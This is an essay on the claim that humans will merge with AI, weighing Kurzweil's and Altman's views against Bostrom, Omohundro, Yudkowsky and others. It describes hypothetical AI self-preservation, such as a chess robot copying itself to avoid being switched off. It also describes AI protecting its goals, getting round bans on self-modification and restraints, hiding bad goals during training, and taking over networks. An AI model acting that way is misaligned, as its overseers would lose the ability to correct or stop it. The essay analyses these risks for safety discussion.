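# The claim that humans will merge with AI rather than face it as a separate agent

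## The picture of AI as a separate agent, and the ways people might merge with it

The merger view is the claim that humans and artificial intelligence (AI) will become one kind of being, so humanity will never face AI as an outsider. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Many transhumanists, who favour using technology to change human bodies and minds, hold some version of it. If they are right, much of the writing about dangerous AI describes the wrong future, because most of it assumes a separate-agent picture, in which a powerful AI acts on its own with goals that need not be human ones. Critics of the merger view answer that de novo AI, which engineers design from scratch rather than by upgrading or copying a human brain, would outpace augmented people. Some add that a merger might leave little that is human.

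The separate-agent picture goes back at least to 1965. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, credits the basic argument to an article published that year by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (The Decoder), the novelist Vernor Vinge objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

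### Why a clever machine might not care about people

Good's argument leaves open what the machine would be trying to do. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this question in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system with any amount of that skill could use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

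Bostrom gives several reasons why a mind much more intelligent than ours might not recognize what is good or act on it, even if there are moral truths. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever it came to believe, or it might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. We might well call this man irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

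Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, not what is probable. Even so, he grants some exceptions: a very unintelligent system could not hold very complicated motives, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. He also thinks it would be easier for engineers to build in a simple goal than human-like values, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. Under the thesis, intelligence by itself does not guarantee that an AI will be benevolent.

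In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi would not be harmless, because advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard illustration, from a conference talk he later published as a transcript (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), is a robot whose one goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, though nobody gave it a wish to live. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarks that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up red in the face to object.

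The same reasoning yields several more of these convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. Better algorithms would improve every future game, so the robot has reason to improve itself. If someone changed its goal, it might stop playing chess, so it has reason to protect that goal. More matter, energy and computing time would let it play more or better chess, so it has reason to acquire them even if others are using them. Omohundro considered precautions such as denying the system access to its own code or making it strongly averse to changing itself. He expected a capable system to look for ways around them, perhaps by building a second program to make the forbidden change for it.

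Bostrom accepts the core of this but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not from a tax-filing instinct, and he thinks an AI could pursue survival for the same kind of reason. He also argues that even a modest final goal could lead an AI to keep acquiring resources. An AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more resources to keep checking that there were 32. But he adds that an agent with no easy way to gather resources may find it not worth the effort, and one that faces rivals of similar power may have no room to expand. He says that strategic considerations among several superintelligences (minds that greatly exceed human performance in nearly all fields) complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

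Together, the two theses imply an AI that is indifferent to people but has good reasons to act against them. People are physical resources and also potential threats, because they may try to switch the AI off or change its goal. An AI with the goal of calculating digits of pi might cooperate with people for a long time, while this served its goal, and stop once it expected to calculate more digits in a world without them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, likewise argues that a powerful enough AI could cause human extinction merely by being indifferent to human survival.

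All this applies to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles an efficient planner with a stable final goal. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would converge on that design. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and competitors can take money from it. He therefore expected a system that can edit itself to remove such flaws, including those no rival has yet exploited. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping a few of them, and correcting them takes effort.

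### What merging could mean

People use the word "merge" for at least five arrangements, which run from a person typing questions into a chatbot to a person who no longer has a biological brain.

The loosest form of merging is using AI tools, which people already do through a screen or a microphone. But the person and the AI remain two systems, and the AI can run without a user, so even heavy use does not by itself remove the separate agent.

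A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. To read signals, it picks up electrical activity through electrodes and uses software to translate that activity into, say, the movement of a cursor. To write them, it stimulates nerve cells. Such interfaces exist, mainly as experimental aids for people with paralysis. A merger in Kurzweil's sense would require an interface that carries thoughts in both directions, richly enough that the person experiences the computer's work as their own thinking, and no present device comes near that.

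A device in the brain that did part of the thinking itself would be a closer merger than an interface, which only passes signals to a computer elsewhere. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the British transhumanist philosopher David Pearce imagines web-connected "neurochips" that supply a biological mind with formal knowledge on demand. Surgeons routinely implant devices in the brain, such as deep-brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, but these regulate symptoms. Nobody has an implant that adds a faculty of reasoning, and to build one, engineers would need to know how the brain encodes the thoughts that the chip is supposed to join.

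Gradual replacement goes further, and so far it is only a thought experiment. Surgeons or tiny machines would swap neurons one at a time for artificial parts that respond to their neighbours exactly as the old cells did, until no biological tissue remained. Its appeal is that the person stays awake and there is no single moment when they could be said to have died. The procedure would require an artificial part that reproduces everything about a neuron that matters to the mind, and a way to install roughly 80 billion of them in a working brain.

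The last arrangement is uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind as software. Nobody has uploaded a person. Besides scanning the brain, somebody must decide which of its features the mind depends on and which are incidental. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, thinks that no one is anywhere near being able to decide this. He compares an upload to the written record of a chess game by Garry Kasparov. The record lets anyone replay the moves, but it doesn't show what the pieces felt like, or whether there were any pieces. An upload might likewise reproduce a person's behaviour without having any experience.

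### Pearce's three futures

Pearce also provides the handiest map of the disagreement. He sorts the forecasts into fusion, replacement and co-evolution.

Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with AI. He expects computing power to keep growing exponentially and brain implants to join human minds to AI. By about the mid-twenty-first century, he thinks, people will be able to reverse-engineer the brain and begin to upload themselves, after which the difference between biological and nonbiological machines will effectively disappear.

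Good's argument points to a future in which AI replaces humans. In recent decades its chief exponents have been Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. They argue that software that can copy, edit and debug itself improves faster than any brain can, and that humans will become irrelevant or extinct unless somebody first works out how to make such software safe.

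Pearce himself favours co-evolution, in which people rewrite their own biology with the help of AI that remains a tool. Smarter tools make gene editing easier, the edited people design smarter tools, and the cycle repeats until biological minds are superintelligent. He concedes that this looks too slow. He expects changes made only through embryos to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, so he puts his hopes on adults who edit the genes in their own living cells. His evidence for this in 2012 was thin. Researchers had given mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests a further edit to dull the pain. He admits that controlled trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades.

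In Pearce's account, the fusion and replacement scenarios both involve autonomous software that improves itself in accelerating cycles and makes human programmers redundant. Kurzweil, who forecasts fusion, expects humans to be part of that process, while Yudkowsky, who forecasts replacement, expects them to be outside it.

Pearce disputes that a digital computer could have a mind, which both of them assume. He holds that a conscious mind binds many separate features into one experience through quantum effects in the brain, and that ordinary computers therefore can't do this however powerful they become. If he is right, uploading would fail and no digital superintelligence would replace people, although he still expects some "cyborgification" of people through clever software. He concedes that his proposal is "little more than philosophical hand-waving" until someone can detect the quantum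 states it relies on.

Showing that machines are unconscious would not settle whether they are dangerous. Bostrom's argument requires an AI that plans well, whether or not it is conscious. Pearce needs the further claim that an unconscious system could not perceive and act in the open world well enough to stop a human from unplugging it. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot would try to survive being unplugged by copying itself onto other machines beforehand.

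### How much time there would be

Much of the disagreement is about the speed of "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) describes a hard takeoff as swift and radical, a rupture in history, and a soft one as much slower and more incremental, with relatively stable machines that do not go through exponential rounds of self-improvement. The difference matters to the merger view because people would have time to respond to a soft takeoff, while a hard one would happen too fast for anyone to steer. Pearce reports proposed durations for a hard takeoff that range from months down to minutes.

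Sotala and Yampolskiy list three things that could cause a sudden jump: a conceptual breakthrough that lets AI run on far less hardware, fast AI that designs ever faster hardware, and AI that crosses a threshold beyond which it can rapidly improve its own software. Such a jump would leave no time to develop a brain implant, test it and put it into many people, so the technology would have to be in place already. A slower, "soft" takeoff would leave time for that work but would not guarantee safety. The same survey describes a gradual danger, in which people hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer replace those systems.

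Sotala and Yampolskiy nonetheless place merging with machines among the more promising medium-term proposals, alongside regulation and physical confinement of the AI. They treat merger as a project people might undertake because the separate-agent picture could come true, whereas Kurzweil predicts that merger will happen. His forecast is harder to support, because giving some people excellent implants would not stop a laboratory elsewhere from building de novo AI. Separate AI would stop being a concern only if merged people were at least as capable as any such AI, and became so early enough to matter.

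Assessing the claim therefore requires evidence on whether a close merger would come before de novo AI that far exceeds human ability. It also requires evidence on whether a merged mind would have human aims, which would remain uncertain even if the merger came first. Bostrom allows that an upload might inherit the motives of the person it came from, and might keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence, but he warns that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Human origins would not exempt such a mind from the convergent goals either, since survival and resources are as useful to an enhanced person as to a chess robot. If the copying went wrong early on, the first merged mind could itself be a powerful agent with alien goals, which the merger was supposed to prevent.

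## The argument that humans and AI will become one

Kurzweil has been making much the same case for merger since at least 2000, in talks, books and magazine articles. He presents it informally, but it amounts to five claims:

1. AI develops inside human society and spreads into billions of hands.
2. The link between people and AI keeps getting closer, from phones to implants to microscopic robots in the brain, and finally to uploading.
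3. Eventually no sharp line remains between the human and the machine.
4. Future conflicts will therefore be between groups of enhanced people, rather than between people and AI.
5. Human values will carry over into AI, because AI will be part of us.

In remarks published in Partisan Review (2000), Kurzweil said that intelligent machines would emerge from a civilization that already consists of humans and machines, rather than arrive as invaders. He expected people to use them mainly to extend their own abilities. He often compares AI with much simpler tools. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, an interview transcript from about 2017, his example is a tool people invented to reach fruit on a high branch. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he traces a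 progression from the first hominid who picked up a stick to GPT-4.

Kurzweil wrote in a 2014 article for TIME that one or two billion people already had AI in their hands, mostly on their phones, whereas films tend to show one or two groups fighting over "the AI". He expects AI to keep spreading because it keeps getting cheaper. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the questions and answers he published about it, he estimated that the price of information technology halves each year. A new device starts out expensive and not very good, and ends up good and almost free. In 2005 this took about a decade, and he expected it to take two or three years by 2025.

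Kurzweil told the Partisan Review audience that computers would first disappear into clothing and eyeglasses and then move into the brain, so that by 2035 or 2040 human beings would be partly nonbiological. By 2024 he had settled on the late 2030s as the date for robots the size of red blood cells, which would travel through the capillaries and connect the top layer of the brain wirelessly to artificial neurons in the cloud. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) preferred such robots to surgery because they could reach the whole brain instead of a few spots and their owner could reprogram them. Later, billions of them could scan the brain from the inside and supply the data for an upload, though nobody has built a robot of this kind.

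He thinks people will want all this because machines can do things that brains can't. His company spent years training one computer on ten thousand hours of recordings to recognize speech, and anyone could then load the result onto a laptop, whereas nobody can load French into a brain. He also expects the change to come through many small steps that each look harmless, so that people never face a single decision about whether to become machines.

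To support the claim that the line between humans and AI will vanish, Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that phones are already "brain extenders", and that it is arbitrary whether such a device sits inside or outside the body. He also expects nonbiological intelligence to double in capability every year while biological intelligence stays the same. If a person's two parts started out equal, the machine part would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, and the brain would supply roughly 0.1 per cent of the total. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) applies this to a declaration in which the United States urged states to keep nuclear weapons under human control. He asks what "human" will mean once most of a commander's thinking happens outside the brain.

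If humans and AI merge, there are no longer two sides to fight a war. In a 2014 article, Kurzweil instead predicts conflicts among groups of people who all use AI to enhance themselves, and says such conflicts already happen. He is reassured by the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that violence has fallen steeply over the centuries. But Pinker's data come from societies of unenhanced people, so they are weak evidence about groups whose abilities double every year.

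Kurzweil's reason for expecting human values to carry over to AI has shifted a little. In 2005 he wrote that AI would be embedded in civilization's infrastructure and in our bodies and brains, and would therefore "reflect our values because it will be us". In the 2024 article he repeats the conclusion but derives it from the economy alone, and says only that AI will be us "in an important sense". In both works he also argues that developers have strong incentives to make AI beneficial, because superintelligence will come at the end of a long series of products, each of which has to find buyers who want their problems solved.

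### What Kurzweil concedes

Kurzweil does not think AI is safe. *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and AI, in which he asks who could promise that robots smarter than people would stay friendly to "mere biological humans". He answers that there is no absolute protection.

Kurzweil explains why with a safeguard he likes for nanotechnology, the "broadcast architecture". Each tiny robot would have to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so an operator could stop the copying by cutting off the instructions. This works only if the robots are not intelligent. An intelligent machine would find a way around it, and Kurzweil thinks a greater intelligence could get around any barrier built by a lesser one. He discusses Yudkowsky's work on "friendly AI", meaning AI that stays supportive of human values while it rewrites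 itself, and calls it useful for discussion. But he did not think anyone in 2005 could devise a method that would guarantee AI stayed friendly.

In the questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil's imaginary interviewer asks what would protect us from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil replies that it would take a still more intelligent AI. The interviewer compares this to the story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. Kurzweil then points to the book's strategy for unfriendly AI, which is to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that AI developed in that society will reflect those values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes, adding that the strategy is certainly not foolproof and that people don't agree on what their values should be.

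He repeated this advice in later articles. In 2014 he called work on human governance and social institutions the most important way to keep AI safe. In 2024 he said so again but paid more attention to what might go wrong. He argued that people will be unable to follow most of a superintelligent AI's decisions even if it explains them, just as the best Go player alive could not fully grasp the strategy of a program far above human level. He also argued that armies will have strong reasons to race for superintelligence and may neglect safety. He therefore also supports technical research, including work on getting an AI to report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks its users want to hear.

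Merger would also bring its own dangers. Kurzweil expected that governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains, and he called the potential for abuse obvious.

Kurzweil offers three precedents to show that societies can manage such risks. Biologists agreed on safety rules for gene splicing at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and he knows of no serious accident since. Programmers have kept computer viruses to a nuisance. The nuclear war that most people around him expected when he was a boy did not happen. These successes did not require anyone to restrain a technology that could plan its way around the restraints, an ability that Kurzweil himself says makes AI different.

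### Whether AI would learn the values around it

Sotala and Yampolskiy classify Kurzweil's advice as a proposal to integrate AI with society. Their main objection is that some AIs may never adopt benevolent values, whatever their environment. As the orthogonality thesis implies, an intelligent AI could understand human values very well and still not share them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy support the objection with evidence about people. Despite a long history of trying, no society has found a method that reliably instils its chosen values in children. Most cult members eventually leave. Some research on violent psychopaths suggests that therapy fails to reform them and may make them more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate others. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that another researcher is more hopeful. They conclude that teaching works only on minds already disposed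 to accept what is taught. An AI with the wrong goals might also behave perfectly throughout its upbringing, and it could probably hide those goals better than a person could.

The examples show that a mind's design affects what it can learn, but they can't show how hard AI would be to teach, and Sotala and Yampolskiy grant that teaching AI is a very different task. Unlike parents, AI engineers can choose the mind they start with, but nobody has raised such a mind before.

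A society could instead try to contain the AIs that fail to adopt its values. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this would require other AIs as enforcers, because people and narrow programs could not hold back very powerful systems for long. The enforcers would have to be trustworthy, so somebody would already have to know how to build an AI with the right values. Integration also needs a soft takeoff, since a few AIs could otherwise gain power too quickly for society to absorb them. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore recommend working directly on AI that is safe by design.

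Kurzweil could reply that they treat the AI as a pupil, while he expects it to become an extra part of the pupil's brain. That reply applies only to AI that people install, and not to a system that a laboratory builds and runs on its own machines. His advice about fostering good values was supposed to cover both.

### Merger as a forecast and as a remedy

Other people recommend merger because they are afraid of separate AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking did so in 2001, in an exchange that began with a garbled interview in the German magazine *Focus*. The magazine asked him whether robots or genetically improved humans were more likely to succeed mankind. Newspapers reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to stay ahead of machines, and Kurzweil published a response on 5 September. He wrote that genetic engineering through childbirth would be absurdly slow, because machines would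 pass human level before the first altered children grew up. Editing adults' genes wouldn't be enough either, he added, because electronic circuits were already about 100 million times faster than the brain's.

Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original words. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published them nine days after the response. Hawking had made the same complaint about genetics himself. He said it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change in the genetic code, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. Over 18 years, that is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. He saw a "real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over, and he urgently called for direct connections to the brain so that computers would add to human intelligence.

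Kurzweil said that this was closer to his own thinking. In his response he had already called such connections "reasonable, desirable and inevitable", but he did not accept that strong AI was something to avoid. He argued that strong AI would derive entirely from human intelligence, and so would be the next step for the human-technology civilization.

Kurzweil and Hawking recommended the same device, but only Kurzweil's position conflicts with the idea that AI will be a separate agent. Hawking assumed that it would be one if nobody acted. So does Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants and who has promoted merger as a way to avoid being left behind. The British engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, also proposed enhancing people by turning them into cyborgs. Several famous supporters of merger favour it because they fear that AI will confront humanity as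 an outsider, so a list of such supporters is poor evidence that it won't.

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that superhuman AI will happen unless humans destroy themselves first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, because only one can be. He concluded that a merger is "probably our best-case scenario", because everyone would then be on one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

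Altman also thought the merge had begun. He wrote that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. These examples fit poorly with the idea of humans and machines joining into one team, because they describe software that steers people towards goals its makers set, by methods that no single person understands any longer. Altman also reported that he had become addicted to the internet and was angry and unhappy more often.

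Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, answered Altman within the month. Hudson doubted that the merge had started and noted that Altman's version "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". If the AI has to want this, its goals matter before any merger, and merger can't be what makes those goals safe. Altman's essay allows that the merge could consist of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that such a friendship is not a merger. It might still protect people well, but only if the chatbot really cared about them, which is what safety researchers are trying to achieve in separate AI.

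Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* proposes a milder version of the remedy. It treats the merge as a matter of degree, starting with writing, which changed how people think without surgery. Current examples include earphones that filter street noise before the wearer hears it and headbands that detect fatigue by reading the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Future devices, or perhaps just better screens and menus, might let a person's AI infer what they want before they put it into words. According to the essay, augmentation is probably the only way to keep up with AI, though we have no idea whether it would be enough.

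In its main picture of the future, everyone heads a company with a thousand tireless AI employees. The employees would also deal with one another in ways that their employer might not understand in detail. This describes separate agents working for people, since a chief executive doesn't merge with the staff and has to worry about what they do unsupervised.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also covers proposals to join humans and AI more closely. Peter Turney suggested linking AIs directly to human brains so that they would meld into one entity. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, criticized plans to build safe AI from scratch and thought uploading was more feasible and more reliable. Turney's proposal still requires someone to build an AI and connect it to a person in time, whereas Koene's would start from a mind that already has human motives, if the copy is good. Uploading would not have to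 preserve the person to work as a defence against hostile AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a population of uploads could protect humanity even if the uploads were unconscious, or were different individuals from the people whose brains were copied.

Altman still uses the language of merger. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a June 2025 essay in which he wrote that the singularity happens bit by bit and "the merge happens slowly". In January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own brain–computer interface company. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, takes this as a sign that his prediction was always a pitch to investors. His financial interest is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but he published the argument eight years before the investment, and its merits don't depend on him.

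In May 2026 he wrote instead that OpenAI wanted to build tools that augment people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his 2017 essay and his statements that entire classes of jobs will go away. The newer promise doesn't require a merger, since a tool can augment its user while remaining separate from them.

Kurzweil's views have changed less. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of an interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, reports that Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* describes another interview, in which he said his view differs a little from that of other AI experts because he thinks AI will go inside us rather than remain a separate device we carry around.

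### A superintelligence made of everyone

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen rejects the idea of AI as a separate agent, but his argument does not involve brain implants. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, he argues that a single stand-alone computer is very unlikely to become superintelligent, because a society of many minds always outperforms any individual mind. Scientists, for example, depend on colleagues, libraries and instruments. Superintelligence would therefore come from better connections within the "global brain", the combined intelligence of everyone on Earth. Heylighen accepts that this would cause problems, but expects them to differ from those usually associated with rogue AI.

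His view supports Kurzweil's claim that AI develops inside human society, without relying on nanobots. It is also easier to observe, since people solve problems together over the internet that none of them could solve alone.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AI need not be a single computer in one place. It could spread across many machines and might take control of much of the internet. Even if no individual mind can achieve much without a society, AIs that copy themselves and communicate perfectly could form a society of their own. They draw on a paper by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who suggest that the distinction between an individual and a community may not mean much for such systems. AIs might then make up most of the global brain and could act against the wishes of the human part.

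I find no answer to this in Heylighen's argument as they report it. We can't infer who will be in the best group from the fact that groups outperform individuals. If AIs work better with each other than with people, his reasoning implies that a network with fewer people would do better.

Goertzel and Pitt want open-source development of safe AI, rather than relying on the network to develop safely without intervention. They see a case for starting while hardware is still primitive enough to keep progress slow. That would give society time to adapt to AI, but people would have to choose this policy.

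### What the argument would have to show

Kurzweil denies that the first superintelligence will be separate from people. This is a claim about which minds people will build, so he doesn't need to refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible. He comes close to endorsing the thesis in 2024, when he warns that new methods will enhance our intelligence "regardless of our values". He also agrees with Omohundro that a capable system would get around the restrictions its makers place on it.

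Some of that denial comes from how Kurzweil defines "human". In *The Singularity Is Near* he counts nonbiological intelligence as "still human" if it derives from human civilization. By this definition, an AI that engineers built from scratch to calculate digits of pi would be human, even if it killed everyone to free up computers. He expects the period in which biological and nonbiological intelligence work together to give way to a "postbiological era", and says only that we may hope our values remain influential in it. Whether readers or their children will survive is a separate question, because humanity as Kurzweil defines it could continue without any of them.

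One of his own examples contradicts the inference that what comes from humans will have human values. He describes the computer virus as a new, fully nonbiological entity that copies itself. People write viruses, and viruses run deep inside the infrastructure people depend on, yet they don't serve the people whose computers they infect. He warns that the stakes will be immeasurably greater once software runs in our brains. An implant could therefore be part of somebody's body and still act against them.

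The market doesn't close this gap either. Social media feeds succeeded in the market, but Altman found them hard to resist and bad for him. Buyers can reject a product that visibly fails, but Kurzweil admits that they won't understand most of what a superintelligent system decides. Buyers also include militaries that want an advantage over their rivals.

Even if billions of people can use AI systems on their phones, the companies that run those systems decide how to train them and what else to do with them. For all future conflicts to be among enhanced people, every powerful AI would have to stay under the control of some group of people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) notes a "curious assumption" of scale in this kind of writing, which presents crossing the limits of the human as both a contest and a universal fate. It may not be universal,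 since a contest usually has losers and some people may refuse to enter.

The strongest objection to Kurzweil's argument comes from his own timetable. In his 2024 summary, he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it, but that the robots connecting brains to the cloud will not arrive until the late 2030s. Even then, he expects them to let people keep pace for only a couple of decades. So for perhaps eight or ten years, AI would be more intelligent than any human, and people would not yet be closely merged with it. He could reply that phones have already merged us with our machines, but an AI in a data centre can run without any user.

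## Theoretical replies: why AI built from scratch would outpace augmented humans

Kurzweil's critics think the gap in his timetable reflects more than a possible mistake about when the robots in the bloodstream will arrive. They argue that building a new mind will be easier than extending a human one, and that a partly biological mind will fall behind even if extended. Most of these arguments are about design and arithmetic, so they don't depend on any particular year.

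### Enlarging a bird

The best-known reply comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He considers an extreme proposal to scan people into computers neuron by neuron before anyone builds AI, upgrade them slowly until they are superintelligent, and let them deal with the problem. He asks whether this is possible before asking whether it is desirable, because people get attached to options that turn out not to exist.

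A computer that simulates a brain in full detail needs far more useful computing power than the brain has, because it must reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought. Scanning a brain that finely would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky thinks a single desktop computer built with that technology could probably exceed the combined brainpower of everyone alive. Researchers would also have had very detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years before the first full scan. To make the simulated brain smarter, and not just run it, they would have to understand how the brain's functions contribute to intelligence. Anyone with this computing power and knowledge of the brain would already have more than they needed to build an AI.

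Yudkowsky compares building AI from scratch to building a Boeing 747, and augmenting humans to enlarging a living bird in stages until it is as big and as fast as a 747, with the bird surviving every stage and not suffering much. He grants that building the plane is hard but concludes that it would be easier to build it first and then use it, metaphorically, to upgrade the bird. Engineers who started with a bird would still need a theory of flight to know what to change.

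Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his views differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky again replied that merging was an unlikely source of the first superhuman minds. He compared augmenting humans to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, which no one could even begin to do until a century after the first cars, and said a car would still be faster than that horse.

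Defenders of uploading argue that a team might copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, just as a builder who could never design a house can still copy one brick by brick. But a faithful copy of a brain would be another mind of ordinary human ability, and making it more intelligent is a different task from copying it.

The copy could run faster than the original, though, and this matters more than the bird analogy suggests. Yudkowsky quotes Vinge's doubt that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. But a thousand years of work by a good human scientist would surely produce something of value, so a plain copy might matter a great deal if it came early. Yudkowsky thinks it would come late because of the computing power and brain science it needs, and the house analogy doesn't address the computing power.

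The bird analogy addresses only the extreme case. Yudkowsky grants that people could usefully connect computers to living brains with only part of the knowledge that uploading requires, so a modest implant might come before advanced AI. He doubts it would change much, because raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is different from taking a Nobel laureate beyond the human range. Caffeine, for example, may help some people think, but it won't make them much smarter than Einstein. If an enhancement produces nobody smarter than the smartest people already alive, finding one of those people and putting them to work might be a better use of the same time and money.

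Yudkowsky wrote that he had no strong confidence that safe AI was easier than augmentation, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough. But he objected to waiting for augmented humans to solve the problem, because the world might not survive the wait if AI turned out to be easier. If AI turned out to be much harder to build than better people, working on safe AI in the meantime would have done no harm. He also feared that regulators would not allow the experiments, and he noted that even geniuses take years to learn their field.

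He has since become much keener on augmentation. In an interview that Faggella published as *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, he discussed it as an alternative to building powerful AI directly. He has also said that he doesn't expect a pause of a few years to give anyone enough time to work out how to make AI safe, and that he would hope for human intelligence enhancement to succeed instead. This is consistent with the bird analogy, because he still doesn't expect augmented people to win an open race. He wants somebody to stop the race while augmented people catch up.

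### The slow part of a fast team

Suppose engineers do build a good link between a brain and a computer. The person then limits how fast the pair can work. Computer designers calculate limits of this kind with Amdahl's law, which the engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about computers with many processors. Let h be the share of the original work that the human keeps, and let s be the factor by which the machine speeds up the rest. Then:

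speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If the human keeps a tenth of the work (h = 0.1) and the machine does the rest 100 times faster (s = 100), the pair works 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9, times faster than the unaided person. A machine 1,000 times faster than the human would raise this only to 9.9, and no machine could raise it past 10. An AI that did all the work itself at the first machine's speed would be 100 times faster than the unaided person.

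A defender of merger can answer that a better interface would shrink the human share. If h fell to one hundredth, the same machine would make the pair about 50 times faster, but only because the person would be doing less. To keep up with the AI, people would have to leave nearly everything to it, which is what they feared would happen without a merger.

The other way to raise the limit is to make the person faster. If an implant halved the time the human part takes, the gain in the first example would rise from about 9-fold to about 17-fold. To match the AI working alone, the implant would have to make the human part 100 times faster too. That would be difficult because, as Yudkowsky told Horgan, nerve fibres carry signals at around a millionth of the speed of light.

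Adding people helps when the work divides into independent pieces, since ten teams can run ten projects at once. It helps less with research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, because the human steps then come one after another, however many people are available.

Amdahl's law covers only speed, but defenders of human–AI teams think the person contributes judgement. Suppose the person's tenth of the work is choosing which projects deserve the effort, and the person always chooses well, while only one in twenty of the projects the AI chooses alone is worth anything. In the time an unaided person needs for one good project, the AI alone would finish 100, of which 5 would be useful, and the pair would finish about 9, all of them useful. These figures are invented, but in reality too the person's advantage depends on how badly the AI chooses. In this example, the advantage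 disappears once about one in eleven of the AI's choices is good.

Good judgement can also come too late to be useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even narrow AI systems sometimes do harm before a supervisor can react. They mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in share prices. A trader with a brain implant would react sooner than one with a keyboard, but would still be slow compared with the trading programs.

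### Copying, editing and rerunning a mind

In a 2012 paper on digital minds, Kaj Sotala listed other advantages besides speed. One is that anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind. Each new surgeon needs many years of training, whereas a copy of a trained AI has all of its skills at once. Even an AI that was expensive to develop could therefore spread quickly. Its makers can also change a copy, test it and go back to the saved version if the copy is worse, but people have no saved version of their brain to go back to.

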